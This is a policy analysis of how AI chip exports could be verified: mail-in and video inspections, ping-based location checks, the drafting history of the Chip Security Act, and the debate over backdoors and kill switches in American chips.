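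### Inspections by video and mail

Inspecting a data center by video saves the cost of travel. Avellar and Grunewald describe two versions. One uses fixed cameras, each in view of another camera so that any tampering is visible. In the other, an employee carries a camera through the building while an inspector makes unpredictable requests, such as to open a particular rack or hold up a code. These requests are harder to satisfy with a recording or an AI-generated feed.

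Nuclear inspectors have long used cameras. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) keeps them in tamper-indicating containers to watch nuclear material, and UN inspectors in Iraq installed remote-controlled ones at missile-engine test stands. However, the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons program before the early 1990s, partly because it concentrated on routine checks of individual facilities. It later began to consider a broader range of information about each country. Inspectors could similarly miss hidden AI chips if they looked only at the sites that owners declare. A chip registry would help, because inspectors could start with the chips that companies had exported and ask where each one was.

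Avellar and Grunewald favor a version of mail-in inspection that draws on work by CNAS (2023). BIS would choose serial numbers at random from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. An owner who missed the deadline would face an investigation or a visit. The deadline is short to make it likely that the chip was already in the country when the request arrived.

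Removing a few chips shouldn't disrupt a data center much. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing center, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them each year because of faults. At that rate, an operator with 2,000 chips would already replace about nine a year. BIS could also lend owners replacements from a reserve stock. The burden on the government might be greater, since embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize replicas and swapped serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

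CSET disagrees most with Avellar and Grunewald about mail-in inspections. CSET considers the method insufficiently secure, while Avellar and Grunewald give random return requests their highest rating for effectiveness. Both positions seem reasonable, because the method's security depends on how embassy staff check the chip. A replica could pass if they only read the serial number, as in the Super Micro case, but it would fail if they installed it in a server and made it sign a challenge.

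### How precise ping-based checks are

Engineers have built a prototype of the ping-based method for Nvidia's H100, using Google's cloud servers as landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald call it "rudimentary" but successful. It shows that an existing chip can take part in the exchange without new hardware, but it is much weaker evidence of how the method would perform across thousands of data centers, some of whose owners would be trying to defeat it.

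*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a design document from IAPS, gives an expected median error of under 100 km, depending on how densely the operator places landmarks. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Light takes roughly a third of a millisecond to travel that distance and back through fiber, so a landmark would have to be in or near the same city as the chip.

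Either figure is precise enough to distinguish Singapore from Shenzhen, but not two data centers in the same city. If a buyer in Kuala Lumpur illegally sold its servers to a company across town, the chips could keep passing the check. Ping-based checks are therefore much better at detecting chips that leave a country than unauthorized transfers within one, even though US export controls cover both.

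### What the checks would cost

Ping-based checks look cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and running 100 to 500 landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, or $25,000 per server. Brass and Aarne's original IAPS estimate was lower, at less than $1 million to set up the system and maintain it for several years, but they expected to need only several dozen landmarks.

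Even the highest of these annual figures is about 3 percent of what the Senate Appropriations Committee's bill would give BIS for fiscal 2027. The bureau might not have to pay that amount, because Avellar and Grunewald expect chip manufacturers to develop the firmware and run the servers.

The estimates cover building and operating the system, but not the other work needed to make it useful. Owners would have to install the firmware and open a path through their firewalls. Someone would have to maintain a registry of chips and their declared locations. BIS or an outside auditor would have to investigate the failures, which could easily cost more than the servers. In the example of a million chips, each of the 45,000 innocent failures would need some explanation, and BIS made only about 1,000 visits abroad in 2021.

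Pings would still be cheaper per check than physical inspections. If a visit to a foreign data center cost $10,000, a figure chosen only for illustration, $12.5 million would pay for 1,250 visits a year, slightly more than BIS made in 2021. For the same money, a landmark network could check every participating chip many times a year, and adding a thousand chips at an existing data center would cost very little.

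CSET reached the same conclusion with a much more thorough comparison. It simulated more than 10 million scenarios, modeling each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it would be expected to detect. Physical inspections didn't detect more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based checks in any scenario.

This is strong evidence about which method is cheaper, because the ranking didn't depend on a particular guess within the range CSET considered. But the number of scenarios matters less than it seems to, because all ten million runs came from the same analysis and would share any mistake in it, such as overlooking a way smugglers might adapt. The result also concerns only relative cost, so it doesn't mean that ping-based checks would catch most smuggling.

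The methods also differ in the strength of the evidence they produce, which detections per dollar don't capture. A failed ping gives investigators a reason to look at a data center, while an inspector who finds empty racks or dummy servers has something closer to proof. CSET concludes that the best approach would probably be a ping-based system with a small number of physical inspections. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar system, with continuous pings, occasional video confirmation, and visits for the riskiest exports or for chips that behave suspiciously.

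### Chips that don't answer

Ping-based checks work only on chips that are installed and connected, so they miss chips diverted during shipping or from a warehouse. Shell companies that reexport whatever they buy may never install the chips either. If a rule required each chip to pass a check within a certain time after export, BIS would learn which chips had not passed one, but only after the deadline, when they could already be in China.

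Owners also have ordinary reasons to keep chips switched off or offline. They may hold spares, wait for a building to get electricity or run a secure network with no outside connection. Physical inspections can settle such cases, but the more inspections are needed, the less money the system saves by using pings.

Location checks may also miss older chips. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says its location tool relies on attestation that works only with Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. The prototype suggests that H100s could also support location checks if someone wrote suitable software for them. Owners would still have to install it, and those who had already diverted their chips would have little reason to do so.

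Voltgrid News also relays a warning that an adversary with enough resources could fake a chip's location. Such adversaries might include the organizers of the largest smuggling operations, which Feldgoise most wants enforcement to disrupt. A ping-based check is likely to work best against small and careless smugglers. Because more capable smugglers might pass it, treating a passed check as proof of innocence would be risky. This is another reason to inspect a few chips at random even when nothing looks wrong.

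### Chips that never move

Location checks don't show who is using a chip. Chinese companies can rent computing time on chips in Malaysia or Singapore, and those chips will pass every check because they are where they are supposed to be. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage and a Risk* makes this a central objection. The same GPU in Singapore might be serving an American firm's cloud customers, or it might be helping to train a model for a middleman linked to China, and its location would be identical in both cases.

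The article's claim that real-time tracking isn't feasible at scale is less convincing, because ping-based checks don't require continuous tracking and Nvidia says its tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The objection about users is harder to answer, because location checks could directly reduce only smuggling, and companies that could no longer buy smuggled chips would have more reason to rent them instead.

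Regulators have to address rentals by other means, such as the remote-access rule that BIS introduced in November. Avellar and Grunewald propose checks on customers' identities and ownership, and audits of how much computing capacity cloud companies provide to each customer, but they rate both as only moderately effective. The audits would also be more intrusive than a ping, because an auditor would have to examine a cloud company's dealings with its customers, not just the location of its chips.

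## What the Chip Security Act requires, from 2025 drafts to the 2026 defense bill

The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism," a legal term that covers more than location pings. In the version Representative Bill Huizenga offered in June 2026, the Commerce Department could also accept on-site inspections or periodic statements from a trusted company that it still has all its chips.

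Lawmakers have rewritten the bill several times since May 2025. Most changes gave companies more time and more ways to comply. A few affect whether Commerce could use the bill to regulate chips inside the United States. An August 2025 draft might have allowed that, while a clause in the June 2026 version specifies that the bill does not instruct Commerce to do so.

### How the text changed

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), S. 1705, on May 8, 2025. A week later, Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House companion, the *Chip Security Act* (2025), H.R. 3447, with seven original cosponsors, four of them Democrats. By February 2026, six Republicans and four Democrats had cosponsored the Senate bill, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*.

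The House Rules Committee's draft of July 15, 2025 shows the first big revision. At the end of August, Huizenga turned the bill into a possible amendment to that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill, which Congress often uses to pass other measures. This discussion draft, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (U.S. House, 2025), still had drafters' questions in brackets. The measure did not become law that year.

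On March 26, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a new version of the bill 42–0, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga's Chip Security Act*. Huizenga then offered another version for the fiscal 2027 defense bill in the U.S. House's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28. The table compares the Senate bill as introduced with three later House texts. The deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law.

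| | May 2025 | July 2025 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for the first mechanisms | 180 days | One year | One year | One year |
| What a mechanism must verify | Location | Location | Location | Whether the chip went to a country of concern |
| Study of workload verification | Yes | No | No | No |
| Later enhancements can serve any national security or foreign policy goal | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
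| Commerce's role in enhancements | Must require those it finds appropriate | Must require those it finds appropriate | Must require those it identifies | May require those it finds appropriate |
| Enhancements only for exported chips | Yes | Yes | No explicit limit | Yes |
| Clause on kill switches | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Clause on chips in the United States | No | No | No | Yes |

### What counts as a chip security mechanism

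The U.S. Senate bill defined a chip security mechanism as any security mechanism that is physical or works through software, firmware or hardware, which is broad enough to include a lock on a data center's door. A narrower clause required Commerce to make companies outfit chips with mechanisms "that implement location verification" before exporting them. The bill did not specify how accurate the verification had to be or how it should work.

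In July 2025, drafters added four examples to the definition: a periodic audit or inventory where the chips are supposed to be; a periodic certification by a company headquartered in the United States, or by its subsidiary, that it can account for all the chips; ping-based location verification through a trusted landmark server; and any other method that Commerce finds convincing. These are alternatives, so a company would not have to use them all.

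The U.S. House amendment of June 2026 calls the company's certification an "attestation," meaning a statement the company makes about its own inventory. The amendment also lets other organizations make such statements if Commerce considers them reliable. This kind of attestation differs from the cryptographic attestation that ping-based checks rely on.

For an American company's statement to count, the company must also certify, in a way that Commerce can verify, that it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips, including over their repair and disposal. An American cloud company that runs its own data center in Malaysia could probably do this, but a distributor that no longer controls the chips after selling them could not. Repair and disposal matter because a chip removed from a data center as broken may still work, or its paperwork may falsely describe a good chip as broken.

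The condition is important because a company's nationality guarantees little, as the charges against people affiliated with Super Micro suggest. A statement's reliability also depends on the records it is based on. But a large cloud company with valuable licenses has a lot to lose from a false statement, and it would usually have better records of its chips than BIS does.

Commerce would decide which methods to accept. Under the June amendment, it could set different requirements for different regions and companies, according to the risk of diversion. For example, it could require pings from a small cloud company in Singapore and accept attestations from an American company in Germany. It could also decide not to require pings anywhere, so headlines that call the bill a chip-tracking mandate overstate what it guarantees.

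### From proving location to ruling out diversion

The 2025 texts required a way to verify where a chip is. The committee's March 2026 version, which Rehman quotes, instead required one to verify whether someone had illegally diverted the chip to "destinations of concern." The June amendment keeps this wording and defines such destinations as countries under a US arms embargo (including China) and any others that Commerce names.

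This is an easier test for a ping-based check to pass. Suppose a chip meant to be in Johor, Malaysia, answers a landmark in Singapore quickly enough to prove that it is within 1,500 km. The reply shows that the chip isn't in mainland China, whose nearest point is about 2,000 km away. It doesn't show that the chip is in Malaysia, since much of Indonesia is also within 1,500 km.

The disadvantage is that the mechanism wouldn't have to detect every kind of diversion. If the buyer in Johor sold the chip to an unauthorized company in Jakarta, the sale could violate US export controls, but the mechanism would need to detect it only if Commerce had named Indonesia as a destination of concern. If the chip then went on to China, a later check could catch it.

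Drafters also changed when a company must report a problem. Under the U.S. Senate bill, a license holder had to tell BIS promptly if it obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user or had been tampered with. The March version, as Rehman quotes it, required a report whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a destination of concern. Companies would first have a reasonable time to investigate or repair the mechanism.

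The later standard could produce many more reports, because a missing reply is a failure to confirm that a chip is outside China, even though it isn't credible information that the chip is there. BIS would get more leads, and more of them would be false alarms.

In June, however, Huizenga made the reporting rule optional by changing the committee's text from a final regulation that "includes" a reporting requirement to one that "may include" it. The June version also loosened the main duty. The committee's version required mechanisms that allow verification "to the maximum extent practicable," but the June version requires them only as far as they are consistent with recommendations Commerce itself would make to Congress.

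### Which chips, and by when

Every version identifies the covered chips by Export Control Classification Number, the code BIS uses to sort controlled goods. The U.S. Senate bill covered the codes for advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, along with some related codes and close substitutes. Later drafts narrowed this to products for data centers. The U.S. House amendment also excludes CPUs and chips that mainly route network traffic.

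These codes classify products regardless of location, so an H100 in Virginia and an H100 in Malaysia are both "covered" in every version of the bill. Whether Commerce could impose requirements on the one in Virginia depends on the clauses that use the term.

If the June version became law in December 2026, Commerce would have 210 days, until July 2027, to report to Congress on the mechanisms it planned to propose. It would have to publish draft regulations by September 2027 and final ones by December 2027, when the requirement for mechanisms would also be due. The 95 days between the draft and final deadlines would leave little time to consider public comments on a new technical system. Commerce could publish the draft earlier, and Rehman argues that outsiders should press it to finish well ahead of the deadlines.

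The mechanisms must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill becomes law. This wording discourages Commerce from waiting for better hardware, but also lets companies argue that a method isn't ready. Foster, the Illinois Democrat who cosponsored the House bill, said Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could carry out the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had publicly called the requirements "potentially infeasible."

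The government's direct costs would be small. The Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the version the committee approved, *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), assumes that BIS would need ten more employees at an average of $240,000 each per year, or about $12 million in total through 2031. They would write the regulations, process license applications, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports. The estimate doesn't include what companies would spend on firmware, landmark servers or audits.

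Commerce could also waive the requirements. Under the June version, it would first have to consult the State, Defense and Energy Departments and find that the mechanisms unduly burdened American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security interests. It would also have to find that its existing export control powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips that escape the requirements. Commerce would have to give Congress at least 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. The 2025 House drafts required seven days' notice.

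The sponsors also offered companies and allied governments the prospect of easier exports. The U.S. Senate bill suggested that better detection of smuggling could allow larger and faster shipments to more countries. The June amendment would have Commerce recommend ways to relax export controls for chips that have the mechanisms, but wouldn't oblige it to relax them.

### The registry power

Every published version would allow, but not require, Commerce to create a chip registry. Rehman objects to leaving the registry optional because its records would help with current enforcement and might later help verify an international treaty on AI.

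As drafters weakened other parts of the bill, they let Commerce demand information from many more companies. The U.S. Senate bill applied only to holders of export licenses or other authorizations. The August 2025 draft did the same, though it included a drafter's bracketed question about what record the provision referred to. The June amendment extends the power to almost anyone who handles a chip on its way abroad, including companies that design, make, sell, guard or distribute it. That could cover Nvidia, a server builder, a small reseller or a warehouse security firm.

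The CBO estimate shows that the committee's March version already included a similar expansion. CBO treats the demand for information as a new federal mandate on companies that don't need a license, and estimates that it would cost them less than $214 million a year in total. CBO doesn't count new conditions on export licenses as mandates, because companies have no presumptive right to those licenses.

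How far the registry could extend inside the United States is less clear. The June amendment has three related powers:

- Commerce may verify the ownership and location of chips that companies have already sent abroad.
- It may keep a record of "covered integrated circuit products," with the location and current user of each.
- It may require people involved with chips on their way abroad to provide the information that the record needs.

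Only the first and third powers explicitly mention exports, but the context suggests that the record, too, is limited to exported chips. The powers appear in a section about exports, and the examples of required information include the users of chips "located outside of the United States." An aggressive official could still argue that the record may include every covered chip, and that Nvidia, which designs chips for export, must help to fill it in even for chips in Virginia. The text gives Commerce no way to demand information from a company that only buys and uses chips in the United States.

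### Workload verification and later enhancements

In the bill's second stage, Commerce would consider improvements to the first mechanisms. This stage matters more than the first for domestic compute oversight because it could have led to checks on what chips do as well as where they are.

The U.S. Senate bill gave Commerce a year to study further mechanisms with the Defense Department. The study had to cover "workload verification methods," which check what a chip is computing, for example whether it is part of a large training run, and ways to change how illegally acquired chips function, which could mean slowing them down or disabling them. Within two years of finishing the study, Commerce would have had to require any mechanism it considered appropriate, but only for exported chips.

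In principle, the introduced bill could have led to workload checks on exported chips within about three years, without another vote in Congress. The mechanisms could also have served purposes other than preventing smuggling, because one of the study's purposes was to find mechanisms that would achieve "any national security or foreign policy objective" that Commerce considered appropriate. Such an objective could have been to limit the size of AI training runs abroad.

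The House Rules Committee's July 2025 draft removed workload verification and changes to chips' functions from the list of things to study. It kept the broad statement of purpose and renamed the second-stage mechanisms "enhancements." *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, a technology trade group's opinion article in DQIndia, warns that the bill's "latest version" could lead to requirements for workload verification. The phrase "workload verification" fits the introduced bill but doesn't appear in the July 2025, August 2025 or June 2026 drafts.

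All of these drafts also tell Commerce to study any other method it considers appropriate for preventing "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of covered chips. Workload verification could still qualify after the phrase was removed, since a check on what a chip is computing might reveal an unauthorized user, but Commerce would no longer have to study it.

The U.S. House draft of August 2025 went furthest toward domestic use. Earlier versions had required companies to add the enhancements before exporting a chip. The August draft dropped the reference to export and said that Commerce must require "any covered integrated circuit product" to incorporate them. Since a chip in Virginia is a covered product, Commerce could have read this as an instruction to impose the enhancements domestically. The purposes still included any national security objective.

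The August draft's wording supports a good argument against that reading. It describes enhancements "to the chip security mechanisms required" by an earlier clause, which applies only to exports and to transfers within foreign countries, so a chip in Virginia would have no required mechanism to enhance. A court could reasonably have accepted either reading.

The change may also have been a mistake. The August draft gave Commerce two years to do its assessment but only one year to report the results to Congress, and it had two question marks in place of the date for another assessment. The missing export limit is weak evidence that anyone planned to regulate domestic chips, because the draft was so unfinished, but it does show that a few words could change which chips the bill covers.

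The limit was back by March 2026. The passages that Rehman quotes from the committee's version would let Commerce require enhancements "at the time the product is exported," reexported or transferred in a foreign country, and they use "may" where earlier versions used "shall." The U.S. House amendment of June has the same limit and discretion, but it replaces the broad national security purpose with narrower ones, such as detecting diversion, preserving American technological leadership and responding to feedback from industry. Commerce could take two years to assess possible enhancements and another two to require them, so the first requirements might not apply until the end of 2030.

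### The clauses on kill switches and domestic chips

The June amendment contains six rules of construction, which are instructions for interpreting the rest of a law. Under each, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" take a particular action. In the sixth, that action is imposing the section's requirements on covered chips "in the United States."

Because this clause uses the word "direct", nobody could use the bill to argue that Congress had ordered Commerce to regulate domestic chips, but Commerce isn't forbidden to regulate them. A prohibition would say that the Secretary "may not" apply the requirements to chips in the United States. Replacing "direct" with "authorize" would also strengthen the clause, because officials then couldn't use the section as a source of power over domestic chips.

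Even so, Commerce would have trouble using the June version domestically. A federal agency needs a law that gives it the power to act, even when nothing prohibits the action. The bill's main requirement covers chips that companies export, reexport or transfer "to or within a foreign country," and Commerce could require enhancements only at the time of such a transaction. These limits do more than the sixth rule to keep the bill from applying domestically. The rule mainly helps settle doubtful cases, such as the scope of the registry.

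Under the fifth rule, nothing in the section directs Commerce to limit any enforcement authority that it or another agency has under the main export control law or "any other provision of law." If another statute let the government require reports from American data centers, the Chip Security Act would not change that power.

The clause on kill switches works the same way. It appeared in the July 2025 draft, which also removed the study of ways to change how smuggled chips function. Nothing in the June version directs Commerce to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's capability or functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism," or that would meaningfully undermine its cybersecurity. Another rule covers location verification that would need physical hardware changes.

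These clauses are weaker than a simple prohibition, which would have settled whether Commerce could require a geofence. The June version gives Commerce a choice about enhancements, so requiring a geofence would be the department's own decision rather than something the law directed. Companies could argue strongly that Congress had meant to exclude geofences, and they might well win in court.

The sixth rule appeared between August 2025 and June 2026. The August draft has only four rules of construction, none about domestic chips. The committee voted in March 2026, so the rule could date from the committee's version or from Huizenga's later revision.

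### Related proposals

Foster's own proposal in 2025 was more drastic than any of these versions. It would have stopped chips from starting up without the proper export license. This would have enforced export controls rather than only detecting smuggling, and each chip would have needed a way to check whether its license was valid.

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, recommended that officials explore location verification to keep advanced AI chips out of countries of concern. Huizenga said his bill "directly supports" the plan, according to Ripon Advance. The bill does share the plan's goal, but it would require the technology by law, which is a much bigger step than exploring it with industry.

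Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would have BIS pay rewards to people who report export control violations. The House Foreign Affairs Committee also approved this bill, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Backs House Committee's Passage of Export Control Legislation*. Rewards could complement location checks, because an employee might know about things a ping would miss, such as an unauthorized sale within a city or a false audit.

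### The 2026 defense bill

The House passed its version of the fiscal 2027 NDAA by 219 votes to 206 on July 22, 2026, while the Senate was still stalled on its own, according to the trade publication MeriTalk. The Senate was then the Chip Security Act's best route to passage. In *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*, Chalfant (2026) reported in August that the act and two other chip bills had been added to the Senate's version. Three conservative groups were urging House leaders to keep them in the final bill. Their letter, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Strengthening the U.S. Export Control Regime*, refers to reports that the bills were in the Senate's manager's amendment, a package of changes put together by the senators in charge of a bill.

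The other two bills are also about China, but neither would require location verification. The AI OVERWATCH Act would block sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. The MATCH Act would prohibit sales of the most essential chipmaking equipment to countries of concern.

The Senate Banking Committee, which is responsible for Cotton's bill, was the last major obstacle. Its chairman, Tim Scott, signaled support for the chip bills for the first time on December 3, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). The next day, Faisal (2026) wrote in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them in the defense bill. Citing Bloomberg, Faisal added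 that Congress might release the defense package that week.

The Senate still had to vote on the package. On December 7, IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026) reported that Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI OVERWATCH Act in the Senate, was urging colleagues to pass the package without delay. Banks said Cotton's export control legislation was "baked into that bill."

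An agreement to include the Chip Security Act doesn't settle which version will become law. In November, Newsroom America described the bill as allowing inspections, company attestations or pings. That matches the later House versions much better than Cotton's original bill, so negotiators may well have been working from something like the June text. But the article was based on an interview with a House cosponsor and may have described the House bill. If the final law followed Cotton's original wording, Commerce would have to study workload verification, and the law would have no clause about chips in the United States.

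## The dispute over backdoors and trust in American chips

Opponents of required location checks warn that the checks would create backdoors in American chips. They argue that any function a government forces into a chip gives attackers a new weakness to exploit, and that foreign buyers will see the function as a form of American control and buy Chinese chips instead. Nvidia argued much of this in August 2025. By the end of November 2026, it had announced that it would require some foreign customers to use its own location software.

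### Backdoors, kill switches and spyware

A backdoor is a way into a system that bypasses its normal access controls. A ping-based check isn't one by this definition, because the landmark server can't use the exchange to read the chip's memory, change its programs or see what it is computing.

A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip. A chip that fails a ping-based check keeps working, and the later House drafts of the bill do not direct the Commerce Department to require kill switches. Foster's 2025 proposal to stop unlicensed chips from starting up was much closer to a kill switch.

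Spyware collects information about a machine or its user and sends it to someone else without the owner's knowledge or consent. A ping reveals a chip's identity and approximate location, but an owner who has installed the software and opened a firewall for it knows about the check. Consent is more doubtful if the law requires the check, since a buyer who objects can only go without the chip. The tracking devices that US authorities reportedly hid in some chip shipments were much more like spying, because they depended on buyers not knowing about them.

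In an August 2025 blog post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., argued against built-in controls that could disable a GPU without the user's knowledge and consent. He did not mention location verification. His objection addressed a real proposal, since the Senate bill at the time would have required the Commerce Department to study ways to change how illegally acquired chips function. He did not object to "optional software features, controlled by the user," such as a phone owner's ability to find or wipe a lost phone.

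A ping-based check required by law falls somewhere between the hardware Reber condemned and the software he accepted. The owner knows about it and it can't disable the chip, but it isn't optional.

### Whether a required check would make chips less secure

Reber called backdoors and kill switches "a gift to hackers and hostile actors." If one mechanism can control every chip, so can an attacker who takes it over. He listed machines that contain Nvidia GPUs, including CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars, to show how much damage such an attack could do. The later House drafts of the bill cover only data-center products, so they would not affect most of the machines on his list.

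His historical example was the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency developed to encrypt telephone calls and the US government introduced in 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy, so investigators with legal authority could combine the halves and listen in. In 1994 the cryptographer Matt Blaze found a serious flaw. The chip attached a block of data to each call to help investigators find the right key, but the checksum protecting that block had only 65,536 possible values. A user could try forged blocks until one passed, then make encrypted calls that the government couldn't unlock. Few people bought the chip, and the government gave up on it within a few years.

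The Clipper chip is a good argument against giving a government copies of users' keys, but a ping-based location check doesn't require those copies. The landmark server needs only the chip's public key, which can't be used to forge a signature. The flaw Blaze found in Clipper let users keep the encryption while escaping the government's control, but it didn't let outsiders listen to calls. A flaw in a location check could similarly help smugglers fake a location without putting honest owners at risk.

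The most direct reply to Reber is that Nvidia's recent chips already have the necessary keys and use them for attestation. Engineers also design signature methods to stay secure even when an attacker can see many signed messages, so answering more requests shouldn't reveal the key.

The check would still add some risk. A ping-based check times a chip's signed replies very precisely, and if the engineers are careless, small differences in how long the chip takes to sign can leak information about its key. In 2019 researchers used leaks of this kind to extract keys from security modules in ordinary computers, an attack they called TPM-FAIL. The firmware that answers landmarks could also contain mistakes, and the data center would have to defend another path through its firewall. Someone who broke into a chip registry could learn where thousands of valuable chips are.

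Engineers can reduce most of these risks by making every signature take the same time and limiting how many requests a chip answers. The data center could also start the connection to the landmark, as a web browser does with a website, so its firewall wouldn't have to accept connections from outside. The landmark could then send its random number over that connection and time the reply as usual.

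The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible," according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). The objection that the requirements are untested supports Reber's concern, because new security software tends to have flaws that engineers find only through use. The claim that they may be infeasible is harder to defend, given the H100 prototype and the alternatives to pings in later drafts, some of which would add no code to a chip.

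A required ping would probably add a small security weakness, comparable to the risk from other remote services that data centers already run. A kill switch would be much more dangerous, because an attacker who took control of it could shut down working machines.

### How foreign buyers might react

Even a harmless check could cost American companies sales if foreign buyers believed it was harmful. Reber warned that backdoors would "fracture trust in U.S. technology," and the Chinese government had just shown such distrust. At the end of July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia executives over possible "tracking and positioning" capabilities in the H20, which Washington had only recently allowed Nvidia to resume selling in China. About a week later, Nvidia published Reber's post in English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in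 GPUs*.

The regulators pointed to American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. They did not need an actual tracking function, or even a law requiring one, to raise the issue. Opponents of the bill can argue that if a proposal alone led to a summons, a law would do much more damage. Supporters can answer that China was suspicious of Nvidia's chips anyway, so dropping the bill might not restore its trust.

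Nvidia denied the allegation more than once. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) described Reber's post as an attempt to reassure both regulators and the public. CPO Magazine thought the post was aimed at least as much at American lawmakers. Both could be right, since a promise never to build such controls would reassure Beijing and pressure Congress.

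The summons is weak evidence of how buyers in Malaysia, Brazil or Germany would react. China is the main target of the export controls, and its government wants to replace American chips with Chinese ones, so it has reasons to publicize any suspicion. Most other governments lack that incentive. Huang gave some evidence about buyers elsewhere when he told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that not all customers or countries would necessarily accept Nvidia's location technology (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). He knows his customers well, but he also has a commercial interest in avoiding requirements that some of them dislike.

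Supporters of location checks argue that they could let more countries buy American chips, because Washington could be less cautious about exports if it could detect diversion better. The argument grew stronger in November 2026, when BIS began to require licenses for sales to several Southeast Asian countries. A buyer in Malaysia may now have reason to accept a check if it helps to get a license.

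In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, vice president of global sales at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois-based seller with a regional hub in Malaysia, complained that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced another layer of compliance. He also said the new licensing rules risked "vilifying an entire region." But if Nvidia's location tool could help his customers get approved for GPUs, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it."

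That is one American seller's opinion, and foreign governments may feel differently about chips in their public services or armed forces. It also depends on a benefit that nobody has promised, since the June 2026 version of the bill wouldn't require Commerce to relax any export controls. More buyers would probably resent having to accept the checks if they got nothing in return.

### Whether they would buy Chinese chips instead

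Buyers who dislike the checks will switch only if they have a good enough alternative. The law would apply to every American maker of the covered chips, so a buyer couldn't avoid it by choosing AMD over Nvidia. Chinese chips are the obvious alternative, but switching to them would mean rewriting software and training engineers on different tools.

Chinese chips probably aren't yet a good substitute for American ones. Chinese companies pay smugglers for hundreds of thousands of American chips, which they would have little reason to do if Chinese manufacturers could supply enough chips of similar quality. Those manufacturers probably have few of their best chips to spare for export, and foreign buyers who worry about American control may also worry about Chinese control.

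This part of the argument could become stronger with time, because a data center's first choice of chips influences its later purchases and Chinese chips are likely to improve over the years the law would be in force. In *Statement of Jensen Huang*, Huang (2026) told senators that the United States benefits when the world builds its AI infrastructure on American technology, which is the principle behind Nvidia's concern. American location checks would also not cover the Chinese chips in a country that switched to them.

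The bill's waiver for undue burdens on American competitiveness would be of limited use against a slow loss of trust. Commerce could act only after it had evidence of the harm, and by then some buyers might have committed to Chinese suppliers.

The opponents' argument depends on all three of their claims being substantially true. The claim that buyers would switch to Chinese chips is the weakest at present. Some buyers would probably object, but few seem likely to give up the best available chips over a check that reveals roughly which city the chips are in.

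### Lobbying over the rules

Chip companies have worked hard to oppose new export rules. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren, the Banking Committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of having "lobbied hard to kill" provisions in the previous year's defense bill, and said he had won. The transcript in Decoding Fox News (2026), *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*, suggests she meant restrictions on selling chips to China, so her accusation isn't evidence that Nvidia stopped the Chip Security Act in particular. She was also attacking Huang throughout her statement. But Huizenga's attempt to put the act in that year's defense bill did fail.

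Other companies have lobbied for the bill. In June 2026, firms that develop location technology backed it in a letter. They may well know better than most whether the checks are practical, but they could also gain customers from a law requiring the checks.

The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, told Huang at the hearing that he hoped for Huang's "full throated" support for other senators' export control legislation. In his written statement, Huang neither endorsed nor opposed any bill. He wrote that the US government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply.

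### From optional software to a requirement

In December 2025, about four months after Reber's post appeared, Nvidia announced optional software that would let data-center operators monitor all their GPUs. It presented the software mainly as a way to keep machines running by watching their performance, temperature and power use. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*, citing Reuters, noted that the software could also indicate which country a chip was in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling.

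Reber's position allowed for such a tool, because customers chose whether to install it. Converge Digest's *NVIDIA Previews GPU Fleet Monitoring Service for AI Data Centers* reports that Nvidia stressed the tool contained no hardware tracking, kill switch or backdoor. But an optional tool could do little about smuggling, because smugglers would not install it.
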